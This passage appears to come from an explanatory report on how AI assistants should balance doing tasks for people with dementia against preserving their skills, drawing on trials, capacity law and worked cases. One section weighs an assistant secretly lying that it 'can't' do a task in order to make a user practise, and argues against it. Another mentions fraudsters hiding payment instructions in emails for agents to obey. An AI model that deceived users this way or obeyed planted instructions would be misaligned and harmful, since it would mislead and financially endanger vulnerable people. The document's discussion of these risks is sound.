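Another reason for caution is that all 22 people with mild impairment spoke for themselves, whereas carers described all 11 people with severe impairment. The complaints therefore faded in the group that the researchers didn't hear from directly. About half of these carers were doctors, who mostly saw the patients in clinics. Meng and colleagues were careful to use carers' accounts only for behaviour that the carers could observe, but this means the study can't show how people with severe impairment feel about being asked to do more.

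Interviews also can't show whether being asked to remember preserves anyone's memory, or whether getting immediate answers weakens it. The researchers interviewed participants only once, about past experiences that some may have remembered poorly. The study probably missed people who had given up on such technology long ago. Meng and colleagues recommend that systems ask less of people who seem tired or confused, and relax approval rules for people who keep showing good judgement. Both ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them.

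### Changing the home instead

Changes to the surroundings, like Ruth's milk jug, are attractive because they let the person do the whole task without making it more tiring. In *I Must Be the One to Change*, carers who had taken a dementia course described clearing clutter, adding labels and checklists, and hanging a large digital clock that showed the date.

Small studies suggest that changes to a person's surroundings can help with particular tasks. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* (Woodbridge, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 72 studies, though only 15% took place in private homes. In one of the 72 studies, researchers removed clutter, added labels and set out a finished example for people to copy. Three of the four participants got better at preparing drinks and setting the table. In another, nine care home residents ate over 25% more and drank over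 84% more when the tableware had strong visual contrast.

Larger trials have tested whole programmes, in which therapists change the home and train the carer. One of the earliest enrolled 202 family carers around Philadelphia in the 1990s. Occupational therapists made five visits and taught families to remove clutter, lay out clothes in order and give instructions one or two steps at a time. After three months, carers in the programme reported less decline in their relatives' instrumental activities than carers in the comparison group did (p = 0.03).

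That result is uncertain because it was the only statistically significant one among nine main outcomes, and the researchers didn't correct for testing so many. The comparison group also lost 24 carers before the follow-up, while the programme group lost 7.

*A Biobehavioral Home-Based Intervention and the Well-being of Patients With Dementia* (Gitlin, Winter and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of a later, more intensive version, which randomised 237 people with dementia and their carers. Half had up to ten sessions with an occupational therapist, and a nurse checked for untreated illness. The rest had up to three phone calls and some leaflets. After four months, the treated group was 0.32 points more independent in instrumental activities on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.55). This is roughly equivalent to each person moving up one level of independence on two or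 three of the eight activities. By nine months, the patients in the two groups no longer differed.

These ratings came from carers, who knew whether they had received the programme. The trial also can't separate the effect of a tidier kitchen from the effects of training the carer or treating an infection.

Other trials of occupational therapy at home have given conflicting results. In a Dutch trial with 135 people, therapists needed to give ten sessions to only 1.3 people, on average, for one to make a worthwhile gain in skills, according to the review *The Effectiveness of Community Occupational Therapy Interventions*. A German trial of the same programme found no advantage over a single consultation.

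An English version didn't help with everyday activities in general either. *Community Occupational Therapy for people with dementia and family carers (COTiD-UK)* (Wenborn, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2021) tested it with 468 people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers. After 26 weeks, the treated group scored 0.35 points worse on a scale of dependence (95% confidence interval from 0.81 better to 1.51 worse). The Dutch trial had one site and two therapists, so its large benefit probably depended on unusual conditions.

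Even so, participants in the English trial fully or partly achieved 91% of the goals they set with their therapists. No comparison group set goals, so some people might have achieved theirs anyway. But the trials of cognitive rehabilitation showed a similar pattern.

More visits over a longer period may not help much either. *Targeting Functional Decline in Alzheimer Disease* (Callahan, Boustani and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that gave half of 180 people with Alzheimer's disease up to 24 therapy visits over two years. Both groups declined. The treated group ended 2.34 points higher on a 75-point scale of daily activities, but the confidence interval ran from 5.27 points lower to 9.96 points higher, so the trial couldn't show whether the visits helped. Most visits included work on mobility, such as standing up, so the trial is also a weak test of changing the home.

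So there is little reason to expect a rearranged house to make Ruth more independent in general, but a single change may well help her with a specific task. Families can test a change themselves instead of relying on averages, as Alan can by trying the jug for a week.

Gadgets warrant more caution. Woodbridge and colleagues describe a study of nine people with dementia who had a safety device attached to their stove. The device let them resume or continue cooking, but they found learning to use it irritating and confusing. Home alterations can also mean more work for relatives. *A Systematic Review of Home Modifications for Aging in Place*, which covers older adults in general, includes a study in which home changes improved people's independence but slightly increased the burden on carers.

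### Sorting tasks with five questions

Most tasks don't belong wholly to the person or wholly to the assistant. *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026), a study of parents of adults with intellectual disabilities, describes a family that divided up the laundry. The parent marked the washing machine so that their adult child could set the temperature alone, but folded the clothes for them. It therefore makes sense to list the steps of a task first and ask five questions about each:

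1. Does the person value doing it? Ask whether they would miss it, because people can enjoy a good lunch and hate cooking. If they can't say, watch whether they reach for the spoon or drift away, and consider what they used to take pride in.
2. Can they still do part of it? Watch them try without help, and note where they get stuck.
3. Would practice keep it? This is more likely for an old routine that has needed the same prompts for months. It is less likely if they need stronger prompts each month despite doing the task every day.
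4. What does an error cost? Consider how much harm it could do, whether anyone would notice in time and whether they could put it right. Too much salt spoils a soup, but a second dose of some medicines could put someone in hospital.
5. How tiring is it? Look at the rest of the day as well as the task itself. Ask the carer too, since a step that takes Ruth two minutes may take Alan twenty minutes of coaxing.

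The answers point to one of five choices:

| Choice | When to make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | The person manages it safely and is content to do it | Ruth fills the kettle |
| Change the surroundings | An object gets in the way, or a change would remove a danger | Alan puts the milk in a jug |
| Prompt | The person wants to do it, and a prompt is enough | The assistant tells Ruth to put a tea bag in the mug |
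| Share | The person can do only part of it and wants to, or may need the skill one day | The agent fills in a payment form, and Peter checks the amount |
| Do it for them | They wouldn't miss it, it uses up energy they want for something else, or there is no other way to make it safe | The agent resets a password |

When the answers conflict, safety takes priority, but only for the dangerous step. If Ruth can't use the hob safely, she can still open the tin and stir the soup.

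After that, what the person values should usually count for more than whether practice would preserve the skill. Peter can say whether he would miss paying bills, but it's hard to predict how long practice would keep him able to pay them. Practice matters most when he doesn't enjoy a task but would be in trouble if the assistant stopped working. He could then keep doing the part he would need most and leave the rest to the assistant.

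Tiredness can change the choice from day to day. If Ruth slept badly, the assistant might do a step it would normally prompt her to do, then go back to prompting her the next morning.

No trial described here has tested these questions as a set. Their main advantage is that anyone using them has to give a reason before taking a task away. Slowness is not a good enough reason under any of the five questions unless it is wearing someone out.

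### Four cases

#### Finding lost tablets

Peter can't find his blood pressure tablets. The assistant knows that they are in his desk, because he mentioned it yesterday.

A full-completion reply would be: "They're in the top drawer of your desk."

If there is no hurry and he likes to work things out, a better reply is: "You had them with you yesterday when you were opening the post. Where do you usually do that?" This gives him a strong clue. If he doesn't remember, the assistant should name the drawer.

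The benefit is modest, since few people value looking for their tablets. But the habit of retracing his steps is useful when he loses something the assistant has no record of. Hints also seemed to do less harm than answers in the experiments with healthy people.

Having the assistant do the whole task is better if a dose is due, if he is tired or upset, or if he wouldn't remember being corrected after a wrong guess. If he loses the tablets every week, keeping them in a fixed place would be better. Woodbridge and colleagues report that, in small studies, people with dementia found devices for locating lost objects and automatic pill dispensers particularly useful.

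When Peter asks "Have I taken my tablets?", the assistant should never turn the question into a memory exercise, because a wrong guess could lead to a missed dose or a double one. It should answer only from a reliable record, such as the dispenser's log. If there isn't one, it should say that it doesn't know and help him phone his pharmacist before he takes any more.

#### Paying a bill

Paying a bill online combines an old skill with several new chores. Peter has spent fifty years judging whether bills look right, but he has never taken pride in managing passwords. *Technology Caregiving* (2026) calls everyday tasks done through digital systems "digital activities of daily living". Some of these, such as recovering an account or keeping a password up to date, have no older equivalent and matter only because other tasks depend on them.

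A full-completion reply would be: "I've paid your electricity bill."

A better one is: "Your electricity bill is £142. Does that sound right to you?" The agent has already signed in and filled in the form, so Peter only has to judge whether the amount is right. If he isn't sure, the agent can add that he paid £85 for the same month last year. Starting with that figure would make the comparison for him. But if he approves the £142 without hesitating, the agent should still mention the difference before it pays, because an overpayment could be hard to get back.

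It is better for the assistant to handle the whole payment when a bill is the same every month or a late payment would lead to a fine. The same is true if Peter has always hated paying bills and someone he trusts can check unusual amounts. It is also true if he now says yes to any figure, because asking him to approve it no longer gives him a real part in the task. In these cases, a direct debit, which needs no AI, may be the simplest answer.

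#### Cooking lunch

Ruth has always enjoyed cooking. She can still open a tin, stir a pan and butter bread, but she sometimes leaves the hob on.

A full-completion reply would be: "I've ordered you a chicken pie. It will be here at half past twelve."

It would be better for the assistant to say, "It's nearly lunchtime. Shall we make tomato soup?" Alan has already put the tin, the pan and a spoon on an otherwise empty worktop, and has fitted a hob that switches itself off. If Ruth reaches for the tin, the assistant stays quiet and prompts her only if she gets stuck. At the hob, though, it speaks before she can make a mistake, and calls Alan if she doesn't respond.

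It is better for the assistant to do the whole task if Alan is out and the hob has no automatic cut-off, or if Ruth is unwell or too hungry to wait. If she is losing weight, getting a proper meal matters more than practice at making one. Doing the whole task is also better for someone who never liked cooking. Even then, the assistant can ask Ruth whether she would prefer pie or soup, and she may like to lay the table.

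#### Writing to a daughter

Peter says he wants to write to his daughter, Helen.

In a full-completion reply, the assistant writes the whole message: "Dear Helen, I hope you're well. I've had a lovely week, and the garden is looking beautiful." The message reads well, but the sender may have had a miserable week and not looked at the garden for days.

A better reply is "What would you like to tell her?" The assistant then types what he says. If he can't think what to say, it can suggest something from his calendar, such as "You went to the harbour on Tuesday. Do you want to mention that?" A mistake in the letter would do almost no harm, so the assistant should leave his odd phrases alone unless he asks for help with them. Helen may be fond of them, and she may learn more about how he is from a rambling letter than from a polished one.

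When the assistant takes dictation, it does all the typing, much like the companion who does the writing in Baltes and Carstensen's example, but Peter still composes the message.

It is better for the assistant to handle practical messages entirely. If he says "Tell Helen I'll be on the quarter past three train", the assistant should just send that. It may also be better for the assistant to write his letters if writing them has become so tiring that he has stopped. He could then choose what to mention, and the assistant could draft the letter and read it to him before sending it.

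### When the person says "just do it"

Suppose the agent asks Peter whether £85 sounds right for his electricity bill, and he says, "Just do it." The agent should pay the bill and tell him, "I've paid the £85." It shouldn't ask again or remark that using his brain is good for him.

He knows the amount, and he is entitled to find the bill boring. He also loses very little practice by handing over one bill. If the agent keeps pressing him, he may stop using it, as the man of 60 in the interviews wanted to do, and then he would have no help at all.

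When someone with cognitive decline says "Just do it," they may be tired that day, dislike the job, or no longer be able to do it and not want to say so. The assistant can't tell which from one request. If they say it about the same bill three months in a row, the assistant could ask at a quiet moment, "Would you like me to pay the electricity bill every month, or only when you ask?" If they choose every month, the assistant shouldn't need to ask again for a while.

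It is more worrying if Peter starts saying this about something he used to love. If he has written to Helen every Sunday for years and now tells the assistant to write whatever it likes, he may be depressed or struggling to read the screen. Taking over the letters would hide the problem. The assistant could offer to phone Helen instead, and someone should ask him what has changed.

The agent should also confirm a request before acting on it when a mistake would be costly and hard to undo. If Peter says "just do it" about sending £2,400 to a company he has never paid before, the agent should first tell him the amount and the company's name, and say that the payment is unusual. This check doesn't establish whether he has the legal authority to approve the payment. If an £85 electricity bill looks the same as last year's, the agent can pay it after one "just do it".

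## Who decides how much help is given

Peter may be unable to use his bank's website but still be well able to decide that an agent should use it for him. That decision requires decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical term for being able to make a particular decision, which is separate from the ability to do the task. A person can also lose capacity but keep the ability. For example, someone who still pays the gas bill from habit may be unable to weigh up an offer to remortgage the house.

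### Judging capacity one decision at a time

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out five principles:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.
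4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether a less restrictive way would work as well.

A diagnosis of dementia therefore doesn't determine whether Peter can make a particular decision. Under guidance from NICE, which advises health and care services in England, he lacks capacity only if his condition stops him from understanding, retaining or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a decision. He has to retain the information only long enough to make the decision. NICE also warns against basing the judgement on a cognitive test such as the MMSE.

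To decide whether an agent should pay his electricity bill, Peter needs to understand that the money comes from his account, that the agent could make a mistake and that he can stop the agent. If he can keep that in mind for five minutes and say what he prefers, he can probably make the decision, even if he forgets the conversation later that day. Deciding whether an agent should manage his savings requires him to weigh much more, so he could have capacity to decide about the bill but not about the savings.

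NICE points out that people with poor executive function can be hard to assess by interview, so assessors may need to observe what they do in real life. Peter, for example, might explain sensibly that he would never send money to a stranger, then send some the next day.

Capacity also changes with time. In *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances*, carers of people with Lewy body dementia described entire days of clarity or confusion, as well as changes within a day. Under Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, a person who lacks capacity on a matter at one time may still have it at another time, or on another matter. An important choice can usually be postponed until the person is thinking more clearly.

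Waiting for a good day doesn't work for arrangements that also have to hold on bad days. *Fluctuating capacity*, an article about a 2019 court case over a woman with diabetes, distinguishes "micro-decisions" from "macro-decisions". In Peter's case, approving one £85 bill is a micro-decision, while running all his finances is a macro-decision because it means making many small choices, on good days and bad. He might make most of those choices himself and still need a standing arrangement for the rest.

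The law presumes that people have capacity, but this does not justify ignoring signs that they may lack it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a council assessed a man's care needs without assessing his capacity. The first judge accepted this because of the presumption. The Court of Appeal disagreed, ruling that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes assessing their needs.

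That duty falls on councils, not software. An assistant shouldn't judge Peter's capacity at all, since even clinicians sometimes cannot judge it reliably, according to *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research*. But if he agrees to three contradictory plans in one morning, the assistant can hold off on anything irreversible and suggest that he talk to his daughter Helen or his doctor.

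### How often carers ask

The person giving help often decides how much to give without asking the person receiving it. For *Resident-Directed Long-Term Care* (2011), Simmons, Rahman and colleagues watched morning care in two American nursing homes for 12 weeks. The 73 residents had an average MMSE score of 14.5. Observers recorded whether staff gave them a choice about getting up, using the toilet, what to wear and where to eat breakfast.

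Staff offered a choice in 18% of 2,766 care episodes and no choice in 70%. The "no choice" group includes 838 occasions when nobody came to give that care or spoke to the resident during an observation of up to four hours. Without those occasions, staff offered a choice about 31% of the time when observers saw them give care. That is still low, and senior staff at both homes reported having had training in offering choices.

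Some of the offers gave residents little choice. Simmons and colleagues counted "It's time to get up now, okay?" as a passive choice, and staff often started helping before the resident replied. An active choice was more like "Do you want to get up now or after breakfast?"

When residents expressed a wish, staff acted on it 87–93% of the time. But residents made unprompted requests in only 6% of observations, and they almost never objected when staff offered no choice. Residents may have been content, or staff may have known what they liked, but the care plans recorded no preferences about any of the four activities, and the homes did not assign staff to the same residents each day. The study covered only two homes, though an earlier study of 20 homes had similar results.

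An assistant could easily repeat this pattern. Asking "I'll pay this now, OK?" gives the user a passive choice, and a user who never objects may just be going along with it.

### Asking early and keeping a record

Peter can most fully describe what he wants while his impairment is mild. NICE recommends offering people a discussion about future care at a suitable time after diagnosis, and postponing it if they would rather not talk. NICE's quality standard *Decision making and mental capacity* adds that people at risk of losing capacity should have the opportunity for this discussion at every health and social care review.

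A general question tends to get a general answer. "I want to stay independent" doesn't tell an assistant whether to fill in a form. It is more useful to ask Peter which tasks he would miss, which he would gladly give up, whom he trusts to step in, and what should happen if he later asks for the opposite. His record might read:

> I want to write my own letters, even if it takes all morning. I don't care who does the tax return. If I ask the assistant to write my letters, it should write that day's letter, and then Helen should find out why I asked.

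NICE advises making the notes at the time, agreeing them with the person, giving them a copy they can understand and getting their consent before sharing it. Peter should be able to change the record for as long as he has capacity. A yearly review is probably too rare for an assistant that acts every day. It would make sense to review the record after a hospital stay, or when his requests keep differing from it.

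The record has limited legal force. In England and Wales, legally binding advance decisions cover only refusals of medical treatment. A note about letters is an advance statement, so practitioners must consider it and be able to justify any decision not to follow it.

Suppose the assistant is following an instruction in the record to prompt Peter to write on Sundays, and one Sunday he refuses. The assistant should stop, because a note about what he used to want is not permission to press him. If he keeps refusing, Helen should look for a hidden cause. If there is none and he still has capacity for this decision, his new wish replaces the old one, and he and Helen should update the record together.

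If a person with cognitive decline lacks the capacity to decide how much help they get, someone else has to decide in their best interests. NICE says the decision-maker should consider the person's past and present wishes and what the person would have chosen if they were able to. A decision-maker who goes against the person's wishes should write down why.

### When the old wish and the new one conflict

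At 74, Peter wrote a note that said only, "I want to go on doing things for myself for as long as I can." He is now 79 and has moderate dementia. Most mornings he tells the assistant, "You do it all," and he seems content when it does. Helen has found the note and wonders whether the assistant should follow it.

One answer is to respect his present wishes. He is the one who has to sit through a morning of prompts, and if he has capacity he is free to change his mind, even unwisely. But it is hard to know what he wishes, because "You do it all", like "Just do it", may not express a settled preference.

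The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the opposite answer in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, a person's convictions about what makes their life go well. He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do that, he thought, so others should follow the choices the person made earlier, a principle he called precedent autonomy.

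Dworkin's main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who was plainly happy. He argued that if she had earlier asked doctors not to treat any other serious illness once she had dementia, treating her would violate her autonomy, although there might be other reasons to treat her anyway. His argument favours continuing to prompt Peter, but only if doing things for himself was central to how he wanted to live. Peter's note could also have meant that he didn't want to depend on Helen, in which case an agent that does everything gives him what he asked for.

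Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who write such instructions know little about what life with dementia will be like, and cannot revise them once they find out. Their interests may also change, and many people never live by an overall plan. At 74, Peter may have imagined that needing help would humiliate him. If he doesn't feel humiliated at 79, the note protects him from something that isn't happening, and making him struggle with a form would harm him as he is now.

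In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that Dworkin asks too much of people with dementia, because a person can value something without being able to survey their whole life. A person who values something, rather than just wanting it, thinks it is worth caring about and would think less of themselves for giving it up. Jaworska held that many people with Alzheimer's keep the capacity to value things for a long time, and that others should help them act on their values when they can't work out how.

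Her view focuses on what Peter cares about now. If he says he wants to save his energy for the garden, he is expressing a value, which should count for more than the note. He may still value writing to Helen himself if he says "You do it all" but is upset when she thanks him for a letter he didn't write.

Supported decision-making helps the present Peter decide, so no one has to choose between the two Peters. Its main legal basis is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). Under it, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use that capacity. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent undue influence and conflicts of interest.

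The UN committee that monitors the convention went further in 2014. It said that when serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, decisions should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences instead of a judgement about their best interests. The Mental Capacity Act still relies on best interests, so it is in tension with the committee's position.

For Peter, support could mean that Helen picks a morning when he is doing well, shows him a letter he has dictated and one the assistant has written, and asks which he would like to send. Under NICE guidance, he should also choose who supports him, the options should be balanced, and he may need more than one session. Whoever words the options can still steer his answer. That includes the assistant, particularly if its maker earns more when users delegate more.

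The last position is dignity of risk, the idea that protecting people from every risk denies them a normal life. Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis, who argue that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. People usually invoke this idea to defend letting someone cook or go out alone, but losing a skill is also a risk. On this view, Peter may hand over his letters and risk losing the skill, just as he may make lunch and risk burning a saucepan.

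For everyday tasks, these positions allow a compromise. The assistant can do what Peter asks this morning without treating it as a standing instruction. It can keep offering him the parts of a task he still seems to value, and Helen can raise the larger question with him on a good day. Dworkin's argument is strongest when the earlier wish was specific and deeply held, so a vague sentence about independence is a poor reason to make Peter do paperwork if he is content to leave it to the assistant.

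### Holding back without saying so

An assistant might also decide to give Peter less help for his own good without telling him. For example, he asks it to fill in a form, and although it could easily do the whole form, it replies, "I can't do that one. What's your date of birth?"

There is a reasonable case for this. An explanation such as "I'm leaving this to you so that you don't lose the skill" may shame Peter, and he may forget it and have to hear it again tomorrow. Therapists who fade their prompts don't announce each reduction. Alan doesn't tell Ruth that he is counting to ten before he speaks. If Peter feels that he managed the form himself, he may be more willing to try the next one.

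The case against saying "I can't" is stronger. It is a lie, and Peter would struggle to detect it. If he doesn't know that full help is available, he can't insist on it, complain or ask someone else. He may blame himself for failing to work the machine. If he finds out, he may stop trusting the assistant about things that matter more, such as whether he has taken his tablets. The benefit meant to justify the lie is also unproven. And a company could claim that any failure or cost-cutting was for the user's own good.

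Most of the advantages don't require secrecy. Peter can agree beforehand that the assistant will usually let him try first. After that, it needn't announce every pause or hint, as long as it answers truthfully when he asks and does the task when he insists. It can ask, "Shall we do this together, or would you like me to do it?" as quickly as it can tell the lie. If he can no longer understand such an agreement, whoever decides for him should know how the assistant is behaving and be able to change it.

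### Exploiting vulnerability, and developers' rules on reliance

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A company can therefore breach the ban without intending harm.

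The article protects people against predatory design more than against too much help. A shopping agent could well fall under the ban if it learned that Peter agrees to anything after six in the evening and sold him expensive subscriptions then. An agent that pays his bills at his request while his skill slowly fades probably wouldn't, because that is hard to call exploitation and the harm is gradual and difficult to prove.

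Developers' own rules deal with reliance more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance is acceptable if it is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

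Peter's note resembles such a statement, though he wanted to keep his abilities rather than improve them. But the test doesn't settle his case, because on reflection he might have endorsed one kind of reliance at 74 and another at 79. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". That weighs against secretly withholding help. They acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions.

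OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly cover. Human agency is now one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another value is faithfulness to human intent, and a new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

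These values conflict when Peter says "You do it all." Doing the whole task respects what he intends this morning, but leaving him a part of it may better serve his agency. If the assistant remembers his note, it has a reason to offer him that part, but not a reason to refuse his request.

### Carer access, spending limits and fraud

An assistant that can spend money needs firmer limits than one that only talks. Families often deal with this by giving a relative the password, which lets the relative do everything and leaves no record of who did what. It is safer to separate the permissions. Peter and Helen might settle on these:

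| Permission | What it lets Helen do | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Hear about unusual payments | On |
| Viewing | See everything he buys | Off, with a monthly total instead |
| Approval | Confirm a payment before it goes out | Only for new payees and amounts over £150 |
| Acting | Make payments herself | Only with legal authority |
| Settings | Change limits or permissions | Only together with Peter |

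Helen has no legal authority over Peter's money just because she is his daughter. In England and Wales, he can give her that authority through a lasting power of attorney, but only while he has the capacity to make one. Once he lacks capacity for a decision, she must act in his best interests. If he loses capacity before making the power of attorney, she may have to apply to the Court of Protection to become his deputy.

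Some of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed resented needing a relative to confirm things they could decide themselves, so requiring a relative's approval should be the exception. The researchers recommend letting users see which decisions need someone else and why, say how involved they want carers to be, and mark decisions they consider their own.

Spending limits have to cover totals as well as single payments. If the agent can pay up to £150 at a time without approval, a fraudster who gets £150 through every day takes £4,500 in 30 days. If the agent can use only a separate account that receives £600 a month for bills, Peter can lose at most about £600 in a month, provided the account has no overdraft and no money left over from earlier months. The bank should enforce these limits, because a caller might persuade Peter or the agent to change a setting in the app.

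A fraudulent caller may persuade Peter to tell the agent to pay. A face or fingerprint check doesn't prevent this, because it shows that he is holding the phone, not that he understands the payment. Delaying payments to new payees by a day or two gives him or Helen time to notice the fraud.

A fraudster can also target the agent directly by hiding instructions in an email or web page. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat such instructions as information, not commands. Claude therefore shouldn't pay an invoice just because it reads "pay this account immediately". But a model may not always follow this rule, so the limits at the bank are still necessary.

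The fraudster may also be a relative. NICE warns that the person someone chooses to help them make decisions may be pressuring them. So the record should include Helen's own payments, and a second person, such as her brother, could receive the monthly total.

Suppose Peter later says, "Stop telling Helen what I buy." He may want his privacy back, and if he has capacity he is entitled to it. But a scammer may have told him to keep a payment secret, or Helen may have been taking his money. Because the assistant can't tell which, it could ask whether he would like someone else to get the alerts, and hold any payment to a new payee for a few days while leaving his ordinary shopping alone. If he still wants the alerts off and there is no reason to doubt his capacity, it should turn them off.

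## Checking whether help is eroding ability as decline continues

Suppose Peter's agent has ordered the groceries every week since January. In July it is unavailable for a day, and Peter can't place the order himself, although he could in January. Helen blames the agent, but six more months of illness could equally explain the failure. Illness and lack of practice would both lower his score on this task over the same months, so measuring the task more carefully won't separate their effects. To separate them, Helen needs to compare his grocery ordering with something that the illness affects and the agent doesn't.

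### How fast everyday function usually declines

One comparison is with other people who have the same disease. *Neuropsychiatric symptom profile in neurocognitive disorders and their relationship with functional decline* (Zhu, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) followed nearly 13,000 Americans with mild cognitive impairment or dementia for an average of about four years. Someone who knew each participant well rated them on ten everyday activities, each from 0 (normal) to 3 (dependent). *Representativeness of European clinical trial populations in mild Alzheimer's disease dementia* (Reed, Belger and colleagues, 2018) covers 566 people with mild Alzheimer's disease living at home in France, Germany or the UK.

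| Group | Scale | Average loss | Share of the scale per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (Zhu) | 0–30 | 3.1 points a year | 10% |
| Lewy body disease (Zhu) | 0–30 | 3.1 points a year | 10% |
| Behavioural frontotemporal dementia (Zhu) | 0–30 | 4.1 points a year | 14% |
| Mild Alzheimer's, basic activities (Reed) | 0–22 | 1.8 points in 18 months | 5% |
| Mild Alzheimer's, instrumental activities (Reed) | 0–56 | 7.3 points in 18 months | 9% |

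Individuals differ a great deal from these averages. In Alzheimer's disease, people with apathy (a loss of motivation) declined about 0.8 points a year faster than people without it, while depression made no clear difference. Decline also tends to speed up during the early stages, according to *Decline in cognitively complex everyday activities accelerates along the Alzheimer’s disease continuum*. In *Age-Dependent Functional Decline and Recovery Patterns After Dementia Diagnosis in the Oldest-Old*, people diagnosed at 85–89 functioned about as well as people without dementia until they were around 85, then declined steeply. So a sudden acceleration doesn't prove that someone has been helping too much.

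The averages also can't show how fast the illness alone would reduce function, because the people in these studies were getting ordinary help from their families, and the figures include any harm that such help does. If Peter's agent takes over the shopping, Helen might rate him "dependent" on that item the same day, before he has lost any ability.

Carers' ratings may exaggerate decline as well. Martyr, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia*, studied 1,537 people in Britain over two years. People's ratings of their own everyday function worsened about as fast as their scores on a cognitive test, but carers' ratings worsened faster. The gap between the two sets of ratings grew from 8.3 to 10.7 points on a 33-point scale. Either function falls faster than cognition, or carers increasingly overestimate the difficulties.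 Dropout would have made decline look smaller than it was, because only 851 people were still taking part after two years and those who left had been doing worse.

So these rates are mainly useful as a rough warning sign. If Peter declines two or three times as fast as average, someone should look for a cause.

### Unaided probes

Watching Peter's ordinary week won't show what he can do alone, because the agent is always there. Gaps between what people can do and what they do are common. In *Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning*, a study of older adults, 21.5% could do more in domestic life than they did, and 16.3% could do more in self-care.

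An unaided probe is a short, safe occasion on which helpers withhold help to see what the person can do alone. For Peter's groceries, it could go like this:

1. Peter agrees in advance that the agent will sometimes hold back, and he can end a probe whenever he likes.
2. The agent blocks the final payment, so a mistake costs nothing. For cooking, Helen could leave the hob switched off at the wall. Nobody should test whether he knows his tablets by letting him take them.
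3. The agent asks him once to order the groceries and then stays silent.
4. If he stalls, it uses least-to-most prompting. Helen notes which steps he did alone and works out the assistance score, on which a higher total means he needed more help.
5. They repeat this on five days and take the middle score.

Five is a convention, and *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) gives it as the minimum number of measurements needed to see whether scores are stable or already changing. One probe would be far too few, since Ruth's scores for making tea ranged from 7 to 15 within a week.

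The baseline set of probes should come before the agent takes anything over. If Peter's score is already rising then, we can't infer much about the agent from a further rise later. He should also have time to get used to any new device before the baseline, or it will partly measure how well he copes with the device. After the baseline, a set of probes every two or three months is probably enough, with an extra set when something changes.

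#### Ruling out temporary causes

Scores can fall for reasons other than disuse or the progression of dementia. An infection, dehydration, constipation or pain can cause delirium, which is confusion that develops over hours or days. A new medicine can also cause it, particularly a sedative, or a bladder drug or older antihistamine that blocks the brain chemical acetylcholine. Flat hearing-aid batteries, a bereavement or a week of poor sleep can also lower scores.

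The speed of a decline is the best clue to its cause. Disuse and Alzheimer's disease usually take weeks or months to show, so if Peter gets much worse at everything between Monday and Wednesday, Helen should stop the probes and call a doctor that day. She should also ask what has changed, including any medicine he has started, stopped or taken at a new dose. Recovery from delirium can take weeks, so a probe soon after an infection may still make him look worse than he is.

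### Comparing a completed task with a prompted one

The agent could do one task for Peter and only prompt him through a similar one. Both tasks get harder as his illness advances, but he practises only the second. In this invented example, the agent orders the groceries every week and prompts Peter while he books a minibus to his chess club. Each task has eight steps, so the highest assistance score is 40.

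| Middle score from five probes | Groceries (agent does it) | Minibus (agent prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| January, before the agent starts | 9 | 9 |
| July | 21 | 13 |
| After two weeks of prompted practice at ordering groceries | 15 | 13 |

Peter's minibus score rose by 4 points in six months. This is the best available estimate of the effect of his illness and anything else that affected both tasks. His groceries score rose by 12 points, 8 more than the minibus score.

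The excess doesn't show whether Peter has lost the skill or just got out of the habit, so for the next two weeks he orders the groceries himself, with prompts. His grocery score falls to 15 while the minibus score stays at 13. So 6 of the 8 extra points were recoverable, and the other 2 may be due to lost skill or chance.

How quickly the 6 points return also helps explain why Peter lost them. If most return within five days, as quickly as dressing improved in Pittsburgh, he probably still had the skill and had learned to leave the job to the agent. If they return steadily over the fortnight, it looks more like his skill had weakened from disuse and practice is restoring it. A few more weeks of practice would show whether the last 2 points also return.

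#### What would weaken the conclusion

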